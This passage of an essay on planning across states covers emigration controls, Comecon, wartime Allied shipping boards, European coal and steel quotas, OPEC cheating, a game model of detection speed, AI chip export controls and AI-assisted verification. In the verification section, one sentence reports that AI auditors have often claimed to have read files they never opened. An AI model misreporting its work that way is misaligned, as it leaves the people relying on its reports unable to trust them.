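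The Berlin Wall stopped the outflow. Over the 1960s, departures fell below 20,000 a year, and most of the people allowed to leave were of retirement age. At least 140 people died at the Wall. The closed border also gave the secret police the permanent task of finding out who was thinking of escaping. This links planning to population surveillance more strongly than material balances do, but only when people want to leave and the planner refuses to let them.

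Even the Berlin Wall depended on other states' border controls. Under a 1969 agreement, Hungary stopped East Germans who tried to escape through its territory. When Hungary suspended the agreement in September 1989, tens of thousands of them left through Austria, and the Wall opened within two months. East Germany had needed its neighbours to guard their borders, whether or not they had planned economies.

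West Germany gained trained workers at no cost, as the rival does in the free-rider game. But its government thought a planned economy would make the country worse off, so it would never have scored "both plan" at 4 or agreed to a treaty in which both states planned. States that disagree about planning can still make a more modest agreement. In the 1970s the economist Jagdish Bhagwati proposed taxing skilled emigrants' earnings in their new country and sending the money to poorer countries. People could then leave, and the state that trained them would recover some of the cost.

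### Rivalry and harms that cross borders

A state cannot stop a rival from building better missiles by guarding its own borders. Western estimates put Soviet military spending in the 1980s at around 15 per cent of output, more than twice the American share, and those resources could not be used for housing. If two states would both be safer with fewer weapons but each would gain by secretly keeping more, they are in the free-rider game and need an agreement that lets each check whether the other is complying.

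States can still plan their economies when they have rivals. Soviet planners, for example, were good at moving steel and workers into tank production during the Second World War. Rivalry is more likely to change a plan's goals, so that a state builds radar stations even though its people voted for hospitals. Market economies at war also have to choose between military and civilian needs.

Pollution fits the free-rider game exactly if it has the right costs and benefits. Suppose each of two states starts with a score of 2, and cleaning up its power stations costs 3. The cleaner air is worth 2 to the state that acts and 3 to its neighbour downwind. (The wind changes, so this works in both directions.) A state that acts alone ends up with 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, and its neighbour with 2 + 3 = 5. If both act, each gets 2 + 2 + 3 − 3 = 4. A fence can't keep out dirty air, so the states need an enforceable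 agreement. Market economies have the same problem, because soot crosses their borders too. Until its neighbours cooperate, a planner can still meet its targets for bread and steel, but not a target for clean air.

### Whether states could share a plan

A single plan for all states would close all these channels, because nobody would be outside it. Robbins thought the idea admirable but probably unworkable. His main example was wages. If the world authority pays an American and a Russian equally for the same effort, their wages no longer reflect how much more the American produces with better land and machines, and the planner cannot calculate costs properly. If it pays them according to what they produce, it gives up equality. The authority could record wages based on output in its accounts and still pay equally for equal effort, but workers in Sweden or Britain would then have to accept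 incomes not much above the Italian level of the 1930s, and Robbins doubted that they would vote for this.

Hayek reached a similar conclusion about federations with open borders. In *The Economic Conditions of Interstate Federalism*, a 1939 essay republished by FEE, he argued that a member state could not control prices on its own. If Britain limited its farmers' output to raise the price of milk, for example, milk would come in from other members. Only the federal government could set such a price, but Hayek did not think the member states would agree on whom to help. He asked whether a French peasant would pay more for fertiliser to support the British chemical industry. Some economic powers would therefore belong to no government, and there would be "less government all round". He also thought the Soviet Union could not join such a federation and keep its socialist economy, because it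 would have to let goods, money and people move freely.

In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek argued that a full plan needs more agreement than a democracy can reach, and he extended this claim to planning across nations. A plan for the Danube basin would have to decide whether to help Romanian peasants advance before Albanian peasants, who were poorer still. Nations share no standard for settling this, so the strongest power would decide and the others would hate it. He expected nations to accept common rules but never a majority's ranking of their needs. He therefore wanted an international authority that could forbid states to harm one another but could not tell them what to produce.

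The argument is strong against a detailed world plan but weaker against limited cooperation. Germans now help pay for roads in Portugal through the European Union's budget, although the sums are small and the member states had to bargain over them.

The British historian E. H. Carr thought people could start planning together before they agreed on values, whereas Hayek's side thought the agreement had to come first. In *Conditions of Peace* (1942) Carr proposed a European Planning Authority that would grow out of wartime controls and the relief work that followed. He expected people to learn to agree by running railways and rebuilding towns together. Carr had already argued that free trade was never neutral, because it suited Britain when British industry was strongest. Hayek replied that "international" planning would be a disguise for rule by the great powers, which was a fair worry, since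 Carr expected them to lead.

Barbara Wootton, Hayek's opponent in Federal Union, wanted a federation that could plan for employment and welfare as well as keep the peace. On this view, the federation's voters should decide how much to plan, and its constitution should not rule planning out.

The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal accepted much of Robbins's diagnosis. In *Beyond the Welfare State* (1960) he wrote that national policies for jobs and farm incomes had helped break up the world economy. But voters would not give up those protections, so he wanted governments to coordinate their policies and build a "welfare world". He also doubted that open markets would make poor countries catch up. Robbins expected capital to flow to where it was scarce, while Myrdal thought it often went to places that already had good roads, suppliers and skilled workers. Later evidence partly supports Myrdal,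 because much less capital has moved from rich to poor countries than simple theory predicts.

Carr and Myrdal show that cooperation can create some of the trust it needs, and that doing without planning also has disadvantages. Neither gives a method that the loser would have to accept for choosing between the Romanian and the Albanian.

### Planning in one country

A government could also decide to plan alone and accept some loss of trade. John Maynard Keynes made the best-known case for this in *National Self-Sufficiency*, published in The Yale Review in 1933. He had once shared the free traders' belief that they were "assurers of peace and international concord", but he now doubted it because struggles over foreign markets and investments could themselves lead to conflict. He also argued that self-sufficiency was becoming less expensive, since most countries could learn to mass-produce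 most goods about equally well. Above all, he wanted each country to be free to try its own economic experiments, which it could not do if investors moved their money out whenever they disliked one. He thought goods should be "homespun" when this was reasonably convenient, and finance should be mainly national.

Keynes's argument helps supporters of planning because he treats border controls as a burden that a country may sensibly accept, though he was not defending Soviet planning and warned against doctrinaire haste. A national plan also has an advantage over a world plan, because neighbours can watch the experiment and decide not to copy it.

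A lone planner can also use foreign prices, as the Soviet bloc did in trade between its members. Suppose Poland wanted to exchange coal for Hungarian buses. Each government had set its own domestic prices, often without much regard to scarcity, so those prices could not be used to work out how many tonnes of coal a bus was worth. From 1958 the members of Comecon, the bloc's trade organisation, started from averages of past prices on the capitalist world market, which smoothed out sudden swings. After the oil shock of the 1970s they normally used the average of the previous five years. If oil had cost $10 a barrel for four years and $40 in the fifth, they would trade it at $16. Buses were harder to price than oil because a Hungarian bus had to be matched to a Western model, so bargaining remained important.

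People in the Soviet bloc joked that one capitalist country would have to survive the world revolution so that planners could look up the prices. Robbins argues that the land that grows wheat best may be even more valuable for asparagus or a factory, but if one authority owned every farm and factory in the world, there would be no market to show this. This is Mises's objection applied to the whole world.

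Without world prices, a world planner could still calculate shadow prices, but its mistakes would be harder to find. A Polish planner who suspected that a shipyard was exaggerating its costs could look up what a similar ship cost in Rotterdam, where the seller had no stake in the Polish plan. A world planner would have only figures from inside its own plan. It could leave some firms independent as a check, but this would work only if it let their prices influence its decisions.

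### Foreign chips and models

AI is a poor fit for Keynes's picture of widely shared production. Most of the leading AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026) reports that US-led restrictions keep the most advanced chips and these machines out of China.

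This limits a planner less than it might seem, because a country with somewhat older chips can still solve Leontief's equations for its whole economy. It would have more trouble running large AI models in every ministry and factory, particularly if foreign companies owned the models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and later lifted the restrictions. A foreign government that had used those models to allocate steel could have lost access to them at short notice.

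China proposed controls of its own on 16 October 2026. The draft would add 40 technologies to its export list, 23 of them in AI. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that it would prohibit the export of 14 and restrict the other 26, and that the commerce ministry calls the change routine and aimed at no particular country. 荣 explains that the draft would restrict the core technology of any large model that used at least 10^26 calculations, had at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or ranked among the world's ten most capable models. The draft exempts technology that its developers have already made public, including openly released versions of models such as Kimi K3.

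AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's draft export rules cover the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access to them over the internet. A foreign government could therefore keep using a Chinese model that runs on the Chinese company's computers, though the company or the Chinese state could cut off its access. Running the model on its own machines would make the government independent, but it would have trouble obtaining an unpublished model. Its safest choice is an openly released model, because nobody can take back a downloaded copy.

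The draft would also make a plan harder to share. It would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, as well as agents built for critical infrastructure or defence. The ban would probably cover an AI that planned a country's steel and electricity. Two friendly governments that agreed to coordinate their economies might therefore be unable to exchange the software that ran them.

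### The pressure to automate faster

A government might plan to introduce AI slowly, so that workers have time to find other jobs. Suppose a factory makes shirts for €10 and automation would cut the cost to €8. The government can tax imported shirts to protect the jobs of workers who make shirts for the home market, but it cannot make foreigners pay €10 when a rival that has automated sells shirts for €8. It could give exporters a subsidy of €2 a shirt, which the rest of the country would have to fund. Neither a tax nor a subsidy makes up for falling behind in military technology.

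The type of game depends on how long a lead lasts. If the country that automates first gains a permanent advantage in weapons or industry, a lone cautious planner scores 1 and its rival scores 5, and only an enforceable agreement will slow both down. If the advantage is small and both governments mainly fear being the only one to slow down, reassurance may be enough. If hasty automation causes unemployment and unrest while latecomers can copy the technology cheaply, caution is the better choice even without an agreement. Governments can partly influence which game they are in, since open models help latecomers catch up and export controls help a leader stay ahead.

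Planning could also help a country automate faster, because an authority that can guarantee displaced workers an income and a new job may meet less resistance than a private employer does. The pressure to keep up with other states therefore threatens cautious plans more than it threatens planning itself.

China and the United States have begun discussing a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, and PBS News reports progress. Such warnings could help two governments that both fear an accident, but they would not slow a government that thinks it can win.

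## How agreements to plan across states have worked

The argument's last premise is that agreements between states face the same problems of information and enforcement as national plans. States have shared coal, ships, steel and oil often enough to test this.

### Comecon

The Soviet Union and five allies founded the Council for Mutual Economic Assistance, or Comecon, in January 1949. Its members should have found it easier to share a plan than any other group of states, because they all had planned economies and ruling communist parties, and the Soviet Union was far stronger than the rest.

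Stalin hardly used Comecon. He relied on Soviet advisers in each capital, who told the security police when officials ignored Moscow's wishes. According to *The Struggle of the Soviet Conception of Comecon, 1953–1975* (Radisch, 2017), at least two foreign trade ministers lost their lives for bargaining too hard. Most of the advisers had left by 1956, and from then on Moscow needed its allies' agreement.

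Comecon's rules made it hard to bind members to a joint plan. Each member had one vote, decisions had to be unanimous, and a government could declare itself "non-interested" and stay out of a scheme that others wanted. As Korbonski explains in *Comecon* (1964), decisions took effect only after each government had ratified them and put them into its own law. Commissions of experts did divide up some production, and in 1956 Comecon allotted about 600 types of machine among its members. But officials usually compared national plans after each government had approved its own, when little could still be changed.

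In 1956 Poland cut its coal exports to Czechoslovakia and East Germany despite an earlier agreement. The customers could see that the coal hadn't come, but they had no useful way to respond. The only penalty for a country that fell behind in its trade was interest of 2 per cent a year on what it owed, and in practice it could carry the debt into the next year. Korbonski reports that governments kept trade low because one partner's missed delivery could wreck a national plan. Radisch adds that when a specialised supplier was late, a whole production line in another country might stop, and nobody had authority over both the supplier and the line. Cautious planners therefore built duplicate factories at home, a waste that Comecon was supposed to prevent.

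Nikita Khrushchev wanted to go much further. In June 1962 the party leaders adopted the Basic Principles (reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *International Socialist Division of Labor*, 1962), and in November he called for a common planning body for all Comecon members. He had suggested that investment funds might have to move from one country to another. Comecon assigned specialisations by putting a cross beside a country's name on a list of products, and he complained that this was how illiterate people sign their names. He expected little conflict under the new body, because he thought science could find the one efficient division of labour and good communists would accept it.

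Planners in the Soviet bloc could not tell whether a tractor really cost less to make in Prague or in Bucharest, because domestic prices were no guide. A working group set up after 1958 looked for a common basis for prices but made no progress, since adopting one would have taken an important policy tool away from governments. Today a computer could find shadow prices for the whole bloc by solving one linear programme, without using domestic prices. Every ministry in every country would still have to report honestly what inputs its production required, and the best plan for the bloc as a whole might require one country to give up its factories and grow maize. The countries that gained could promise to compensate it, but it would have to trust them to keep paying after its factories were gone.

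Romania expected to be that country. Its leaders recalled, in a conversation published by the Wilson Center (1964), that when they asked Moscow for help in making trucks, they were told Romania didn't need to make them. They had also heard that a Romanian tractor would cost its weight in gold. They built both anyway and found that the tractors cost much less.

In April 1963 Khrushchev sent Yuri Andropov, the future Soviet leader, to Bucharest to calm the Romanians. The Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation between Yuri Andropov and the Central Committee* (1963) shows how far Moscow had already retreated. Andropov promised that any common body would respect sovereignty and said a unified body was not yet possible. He pointed out that Romanians each ate about 26 kilograms of meat a year, Soviet citizens 40, Czechs 60 and East Germans 70, and asked what would happen if they equalised these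 amounts. Lionel Robbins had raised the same difficulty about wages in a world plan. Andropov also complained that the Czechs, Poles and East Germans were criticising Moscow for moving too slowly on joint bodies for particular industries, and said Romania was free to stay out of those bodies.

The project ended in 1963. Romania's resistance, the usual explanation, can't be the only reason. According to Radisch, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Poland were open to the idea, and the Soviet Union could have gone ahead with them but chose not to offend the Romanians. Korbonski suspected that economists had also concluded that a joint plan would not work without proper cost data. I find this plausible, because a plan with obvious gains would have been worth starting with five members.

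Romania made its refusal public in a declaration in April 1964. It argued that handing control of the economy to a body above the state would leave sovereignty without content, and it rejected the idea of a "parent" party and a "son" party (Romanian Workers' Party, *Statement on the Sino-Soviet Dispute*, 1964, extracts). Tudor (2024), in *The Declaration of the Romanian Workers' Party in April 1964*, calls the declaration a true act of independence. Romania remained a member of Comecon but continued to refuse. When the other nine members agreed in July 1988 to create a common market gradually, Romania stayed out (Los Angeles Times, *Romania Refuses to Join Trade Plan for Comecon*).

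### Who paid for Soviet trade

In *Soviet Subsidies to Eastern Economies* (1982), Michael Marrese and Jan Vanous argued that Moscow was already paying for its partners' obedience. They rejected the claim that the Soviet Union exploited these countries, since it mainly sold them fuel and raw materials below world prices and bought their manufactured goods above world prices. Suppose it sold Czechoslovakia oil for $80 that would have fetched $100 in the West, and spent the $80 on a machine that would have fetched only $50 there. It would have given up $50. Marrese and Vanous estimated that these subsidies totaled between $5.3 billion and $6.3 billion a year from 1974 to 1978.

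The oil part of the estimate is fairly reliable. Comecon's prices followed an average of past world prices, so they lagged when oil prices jumped, even after the Soviet Union got them updated yearly from 1975. The machine part depends on guessing what a Czechoslovak lathe would have sold for in Hamburg. If the machine in the example could have sold for $75, the subsidy would be only $25.

The American economist Franklyn Holzman offered another explanation. Countries that trade mostly with one another and shut others out tend to overpay for each other's goods, even if no one intends a subsidy. If that was the cause, Hungary and Poland should also have overpaid each other for machines, whereas if the Soviet Union was rewarding loyalty, as Marrese and Vanous argued, the pattern should appear only in Soviet trade. Romania had its own oil and bought little from the Soviet Union, so it would have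 received little subsidy even if it had been loyal. The fact that Romania, the least loyal member, received almost none is therefore weak evidence for Marrese and Vanous.

Whatever the motive for the subsidy, Moscow got little in return. Randall Stone worked through archives in Moscow, Warsaw and Prague and interviewed former officials for *Satellites and Commissars* (1996). He found that Soviet negotiators repeatedly tried to cut the subsidy and get better goods, but their much weaker allies outmanoeuvred them. The Soviet side failed to make the subsidy conditional on performance or to check what the allies did after signing. Stone blames the incentives of Soviet officials, who gained little from bargaining hard or following up. This strongly supports the premise, because Comecon had a dominant member with something valuable to withhold, and its agreements still went unenforced. It also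 suggests that the incentive problems inside planned economies spread to the agreements between them.

Some of Comecon's narrower projects worked. Members built an oil pipeline from the Soviet Union to central Europe and linked their electricity grids. They also planned a pool of about 100,000 railway wagons. Each country could use as many wagons at home as it had contributed, and would pay rising fees for any extra. Railway staff only had to count wagons to see whether a country had exceeded its share, and the fees served as the penalty.

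Comecon ended along with its members' planned economies. In January 1991 the members switched to world prices and hard currency for trade with each other. That trade collapsed, and they dissolved the organisation in June.

### Sharing ships and raw materials in wartime

Market economies have sometimes planned quantities together more successfully than Comecon did. In the First World War, German submarines were sinking merchant ships faster than the Allies could replace them. 1914-1918-online's *Sea Transport and Supply* points out that the United States could send two million soldiers to France only if there were ships to carry and supply them. The same ships also had to bring food and coal to civilians.

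Ministers from Britain, France and Italy, with American representatives, formed the Allied Maritime Transport Council, which first met in March 1918. In April it recommended programme committees, according to the Office of the Historian's *Representation of the United States on the Allied Maritime Transport Council*. Each committee handled one commodity, such as wheat or nitrates, and combined the countries' requests into a single import programme. An executive body of senior officials then compared the programmes with the available ships and proposed cuts.

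Arthur Salter, the British official who ran the executive, described its work in *Allied Shipping Control* (1921). One early problem was supplying Italy with coal, which required a long and dangerous voyage from Britain. The Allies arranged for France to send Italy coal from southern French mines, and Britain replaced that coal with shipments across the Channel, a much shorter trip.

The Council could not overrule a government. Sir Joseph Maclay, Britain's Minister of Shipping, cabled the US Shipping Board in January 1918 that he preferred that the Allies agree on which needs were most urgent. Each country kept control of its own ships, and only neutral ships went into a common pool. Raymond B. Stevens (1918), vice-chairman of the US Shipping Board and its representative on the Council, reported that Britain, France and Italy each chartered a third of the neutral ships and let the Council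 direct where they went. The United States refused to join this arrangement.

Monitoring was fairly easy, because port officials recorded every ship and cargo. A government could still exaggerate how much wheat it needed, so Salter had the officials who ran each country's supplies question one another's figures in committee before their ministers took a public position. The Council had no formal penalties, but an ally that abused the system risked losing the use of British ships. Britain owned by far the largest fleet, and a 1917 account carried by Maritime History of the Great Lakes describes how it licensed its ships voyage by voyage. After the armistice the American government refused to continue the joint controls, and the Allies wound them up in 1919.

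Britain and the United States tried again in 1942 with the Combined Boards, which covered weapons, shipping, raw materials, food and production. Japan had just conquered Malaya, cutting off most of the Allies' natural rubber and much of their tin. The raw materials board had one member from each country and recommended how to divide what was left. It could not give orders, but its members worked closely with the agencies that rationed materials at home, so its recommendations usually took effect.

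The production board had the more ambitious task of combining two countries' industrial programmes, and it largely failed. American military leaders would not let a joint civilian body change their procurement orders. As in Comecon, it was much easier to divide a short list of scarce goods than to decide which country should make what. Most of the boards closed at the end of 1945.

These bodies refute the strongest version of the premise. Governments with no authority above them shared scarce supplies for years and mostly kept to their allocations. But they had a common enemy and expected the arrangement to be temporary. One or two members also controlled most of the supplies, and losing the war would have harmed any of them far more than cheating could have helped.

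### The High Authority and the coal crisis

Jean Monnet, Salter's French colleague on the shipping executive, wanted something stronger in peacetime. In 1952 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg gave a new High Authority powers over their coal and steel industries, with Monnet as its first president. The Authority was supranational, meaning that its decisions could bind member states without each one's consent. It could also demand figures directly from companies, send inspectors to check their books and fine them, and national courts had to enforce the fines.

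In normal times the High Authority supervised a market. The treaty also allowed it to set production quotas in a "manifest crisis", but only if the council of member governments agreed. In 1958 a mild winter, a slowdown in industry, cheap oil and cheap American coal left huge stocks unsold at the mines. Belgium's high-cost pits suffered most. In the spring of 1959 the High Authority declared that there was a crisis and asked for quotas and limits on imports. France, West Germany and Italy refused. Governments then protected their own mines, and Belgium's market was partly sealed off while the country closed pits.

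The High Authority needed the consent of the larger governments, which did not want to lose control of their energy policy, and the treaty could not compel them to give it. The Authority had enough information, since everyone could see the heaps of coal, and no company defied it.

By 1980 European steelmakers had far too much capacity and were selling at a loss. That October the European Commission, which had inherited the High Authority's powers, won the consent that governments had withheld two decades earlier, and set quarterly quotas for individual firms. Firms had to report their output, inspectors checked it, and the usual fine was 75 European currency units for every tonne over the quota. Some firms exceeded their quotas and fought the fines in court, but the system lasted until 1988.

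This is the most encouraging case on record for planning across borders. Democracies at peace let a common body limit how much companies in several countries could produce, and the body punished companies that disobeyed. However, the quotas covered one industry with a few hundred large plants and were meant to shrink output, so planners did not have to work out what people wanted.

### Oil quotas

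The members of OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, have set themselves production quotas since 1982 to keep prices up. They decide by consensus, and nobody can fine a state that pumps more than its quota. OPEC's 13 members produced about 40 per cent of the world's crude oil when the Cato Institute (2023) reviewed the evidence. The institute cited cheating and weak enforcement as reasons not to worry much about the organisation.

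The political scientist Jeff Colgan compared OPEC's quotas with actual output, and reports in Good Authority's *OPEC the phantom menace* that members produced more than their quota 96 per cent of the time. Countries did not slow their production when they joined, and changes in quotas did not usually change output. Colgan concludes in *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that OPEC has little or no effect on how much its members produce.

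The 96 per cent figure does not prove this by itself. If the speed limit is 70 and nearly everyone drives at 75, the limit may still be keeping them from driving at 90. The tests of what happens when countries join or quotas change are better evidence, though governments may set quotas to match changes they already expect. Michael Levi, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *OPEC Paper Tiger New Study Says Yes*, called the paper impressive but thought it went too far. In a reply that Levi published in *Does OPEC Matter?*, Colgan made the narrower claim that there is no good evidence that OPEC is a cartel.

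Saudi Arabia has sometimes punished other OPEC members by flooding the market. It cut its own output from about 10 million barrels a day in 1981 to less than 2.5 million in mid-1985 while other members cheated. Then it gave up and pumped more, and the price fell from about $27 a barrel to near $10. Saudi Arabia had waited so long because the punishment hurt it as well.

Since 2016 OPEC has coordinated with Russia and other producers in a group called OPEC+. The group judges members by the average of several outside estimates instead of relying on their own reports. This monitoring is much better than in the 1980s, when some members would not show their books to the accountants OPEC had hired. Since 2020 the group has also asked countries that overproduce to make up for it with later cuts. Members still exceed their quotas. In March 2025 Kazakhstan produced about 1.85 million barrels a day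 against a quota of 1.47 million. Its energy minister said the government could not order cuts at its largest fields, which foreign companies help to run. That spring the group began raising output faster than it had planned, and many traders saw this as a Saudi warning to members that were overproducing.

### How quickly states must catch a cheat

The free-rider game, in which each state scores 4 a year for cooperating, 5 for cheating and 2 after a breakdown, can also show when faster detection should help. Cheating gains 1 point a year until the other state finds out, and loses 2 points a year afterwards. Let δ be the weight a government puts on next year compared with this year, and k the number of years detection takes. The total gain is (1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ), and the total loss is 2δ^k/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when the loss is at least as large as the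 gain, which simplifies to δ^k ≥ 1/3.

| Years until detection (k) | Lowest δ at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.76 |
| 12 | 0.91 |

If a breach takes four years to detect, a government has reason to keep an agreement only if it values a benefit next year at about three quarters or more of the same benefit this year. A minister who expects to lose office soon may value next year's benefit at less than that.

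But if a government is patient, with a δ of 0.9, cooperation holds in this example even when detection takes ten years. Speed matters much more when a breakdown would do little harm. If each state scored 3.75 after a breakdown instead of 2, δ^k would have to be at least 0.8, and the same government would cheat unless its partner could catch it within two years.

This helps explain the record. If cooperation had broken down in 1918, the Allies could have lost the war. In Comecon, Poland's customers had nowhere better to buy coal, so Poland could expect them to keep trading after it broke its word. The model depends on the victim carrying out its threat, and Comecon's members mostly didn't.

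The inspectors in all these cases counted coal, ships, steel and oil, and rarely needed information about individuals other than the managers who signed the reports. An agreement to stop people emigrating would need such information, as Hungary's border deal with East Germany did. For ordinary goods, though, planning across states provides little further evidence that planning requires population surveillance.

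### What AI could add to verification

AI can make large physical movements harder to hide. Ships carry transponders that broadcast their position, but a captain who is smuggling oil or fishing illegally can switch the transponder off. Radar satellites still detect the metal hull at night and through cloud, and AI can search millions of radar images for ships. In a 2025 paper in *Science*, Jennifer Raynor and colleagues used this method to study marine reserves that ban industrial fishing. Transponder data alone missed almost 90 per cent of the fishing vessels that radar detected there. But the researchers found very little fishing in most of the reserves, so monitoring can also show that states are keeping a promise. Analysts already use satellite images to estimate oil stocks, by measuring the shadows inside storage tanks whose roofs float on the oil.

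Fast detection is less useful if it is often wrong. Suppose a system catches every cheat within a year but also accuses an honest state one year in ten. If every accusation ended the agreement, the lowest δ that sustains cooperation would rise only slightly, from 0.33 to 0.37. But the agreement would last only ten years on average, even if nobody cheated. States would do better to treat an AI's alert as a reason to send human inspectors. They would also need to check the AI's work, because AI auditors have often claimed to have read files they never opened.

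Satellites can't settle what each state ought to receive or produce. OPEC+ members want high estimates of their capacity, because a larger capacity can justify a larger quota. Soviet managers had reason to understate their capacity, because they wanted low targets. In the mid-1980s Kuwait raised its reported oil reserves by more than a third, while OPEC members were arguing over whether quotas should depend on reserves. In November 2025 OPEC+ agreed to have members' maximum capacity assessed during 2026 and to use the results in setting output levels for 2027. AI could help geologists analyse the wells, but only if governments hand over the data, because satellites can't measure oil that is still in the ground.

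Some governments refuse inspections because they fear spying. Secret calculation of the kind Danish beet farmers used could let them prove that a total is below a limit without revealing the figures behind it. This method would not show that the figures were true, and AI makes it easier to forge invoices, photographs and sensor readings. Inspectors would have to compare sources that no single ministry could fake all at once, such as a mine's electricity use, its rail shipments and its customers' receipts.

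Similar methods might support an agreement to slow down automation, which some states would need if a lead in AI lasted. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six ways to check how states use large numbers of AI chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. The researchers think the methods could eventually work well together, but warn that they need safeguards against abuse. Many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them. Protecting whistleblowers requires much less surveillance than watching every engineer, and it works best in countries where people can speak without fear.

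Getting governments to act is still the hardest part. The United Nations Environment Programme uses satellites and AI to find large leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas, and alerts the government and company responsible. In October 2025 it reported that the share of alerts that received a response had risen from 1 to 12 per cent in a year. Most alerts still went unanswered, even though many of these leaks are cheap to repair and the gas is worth money.
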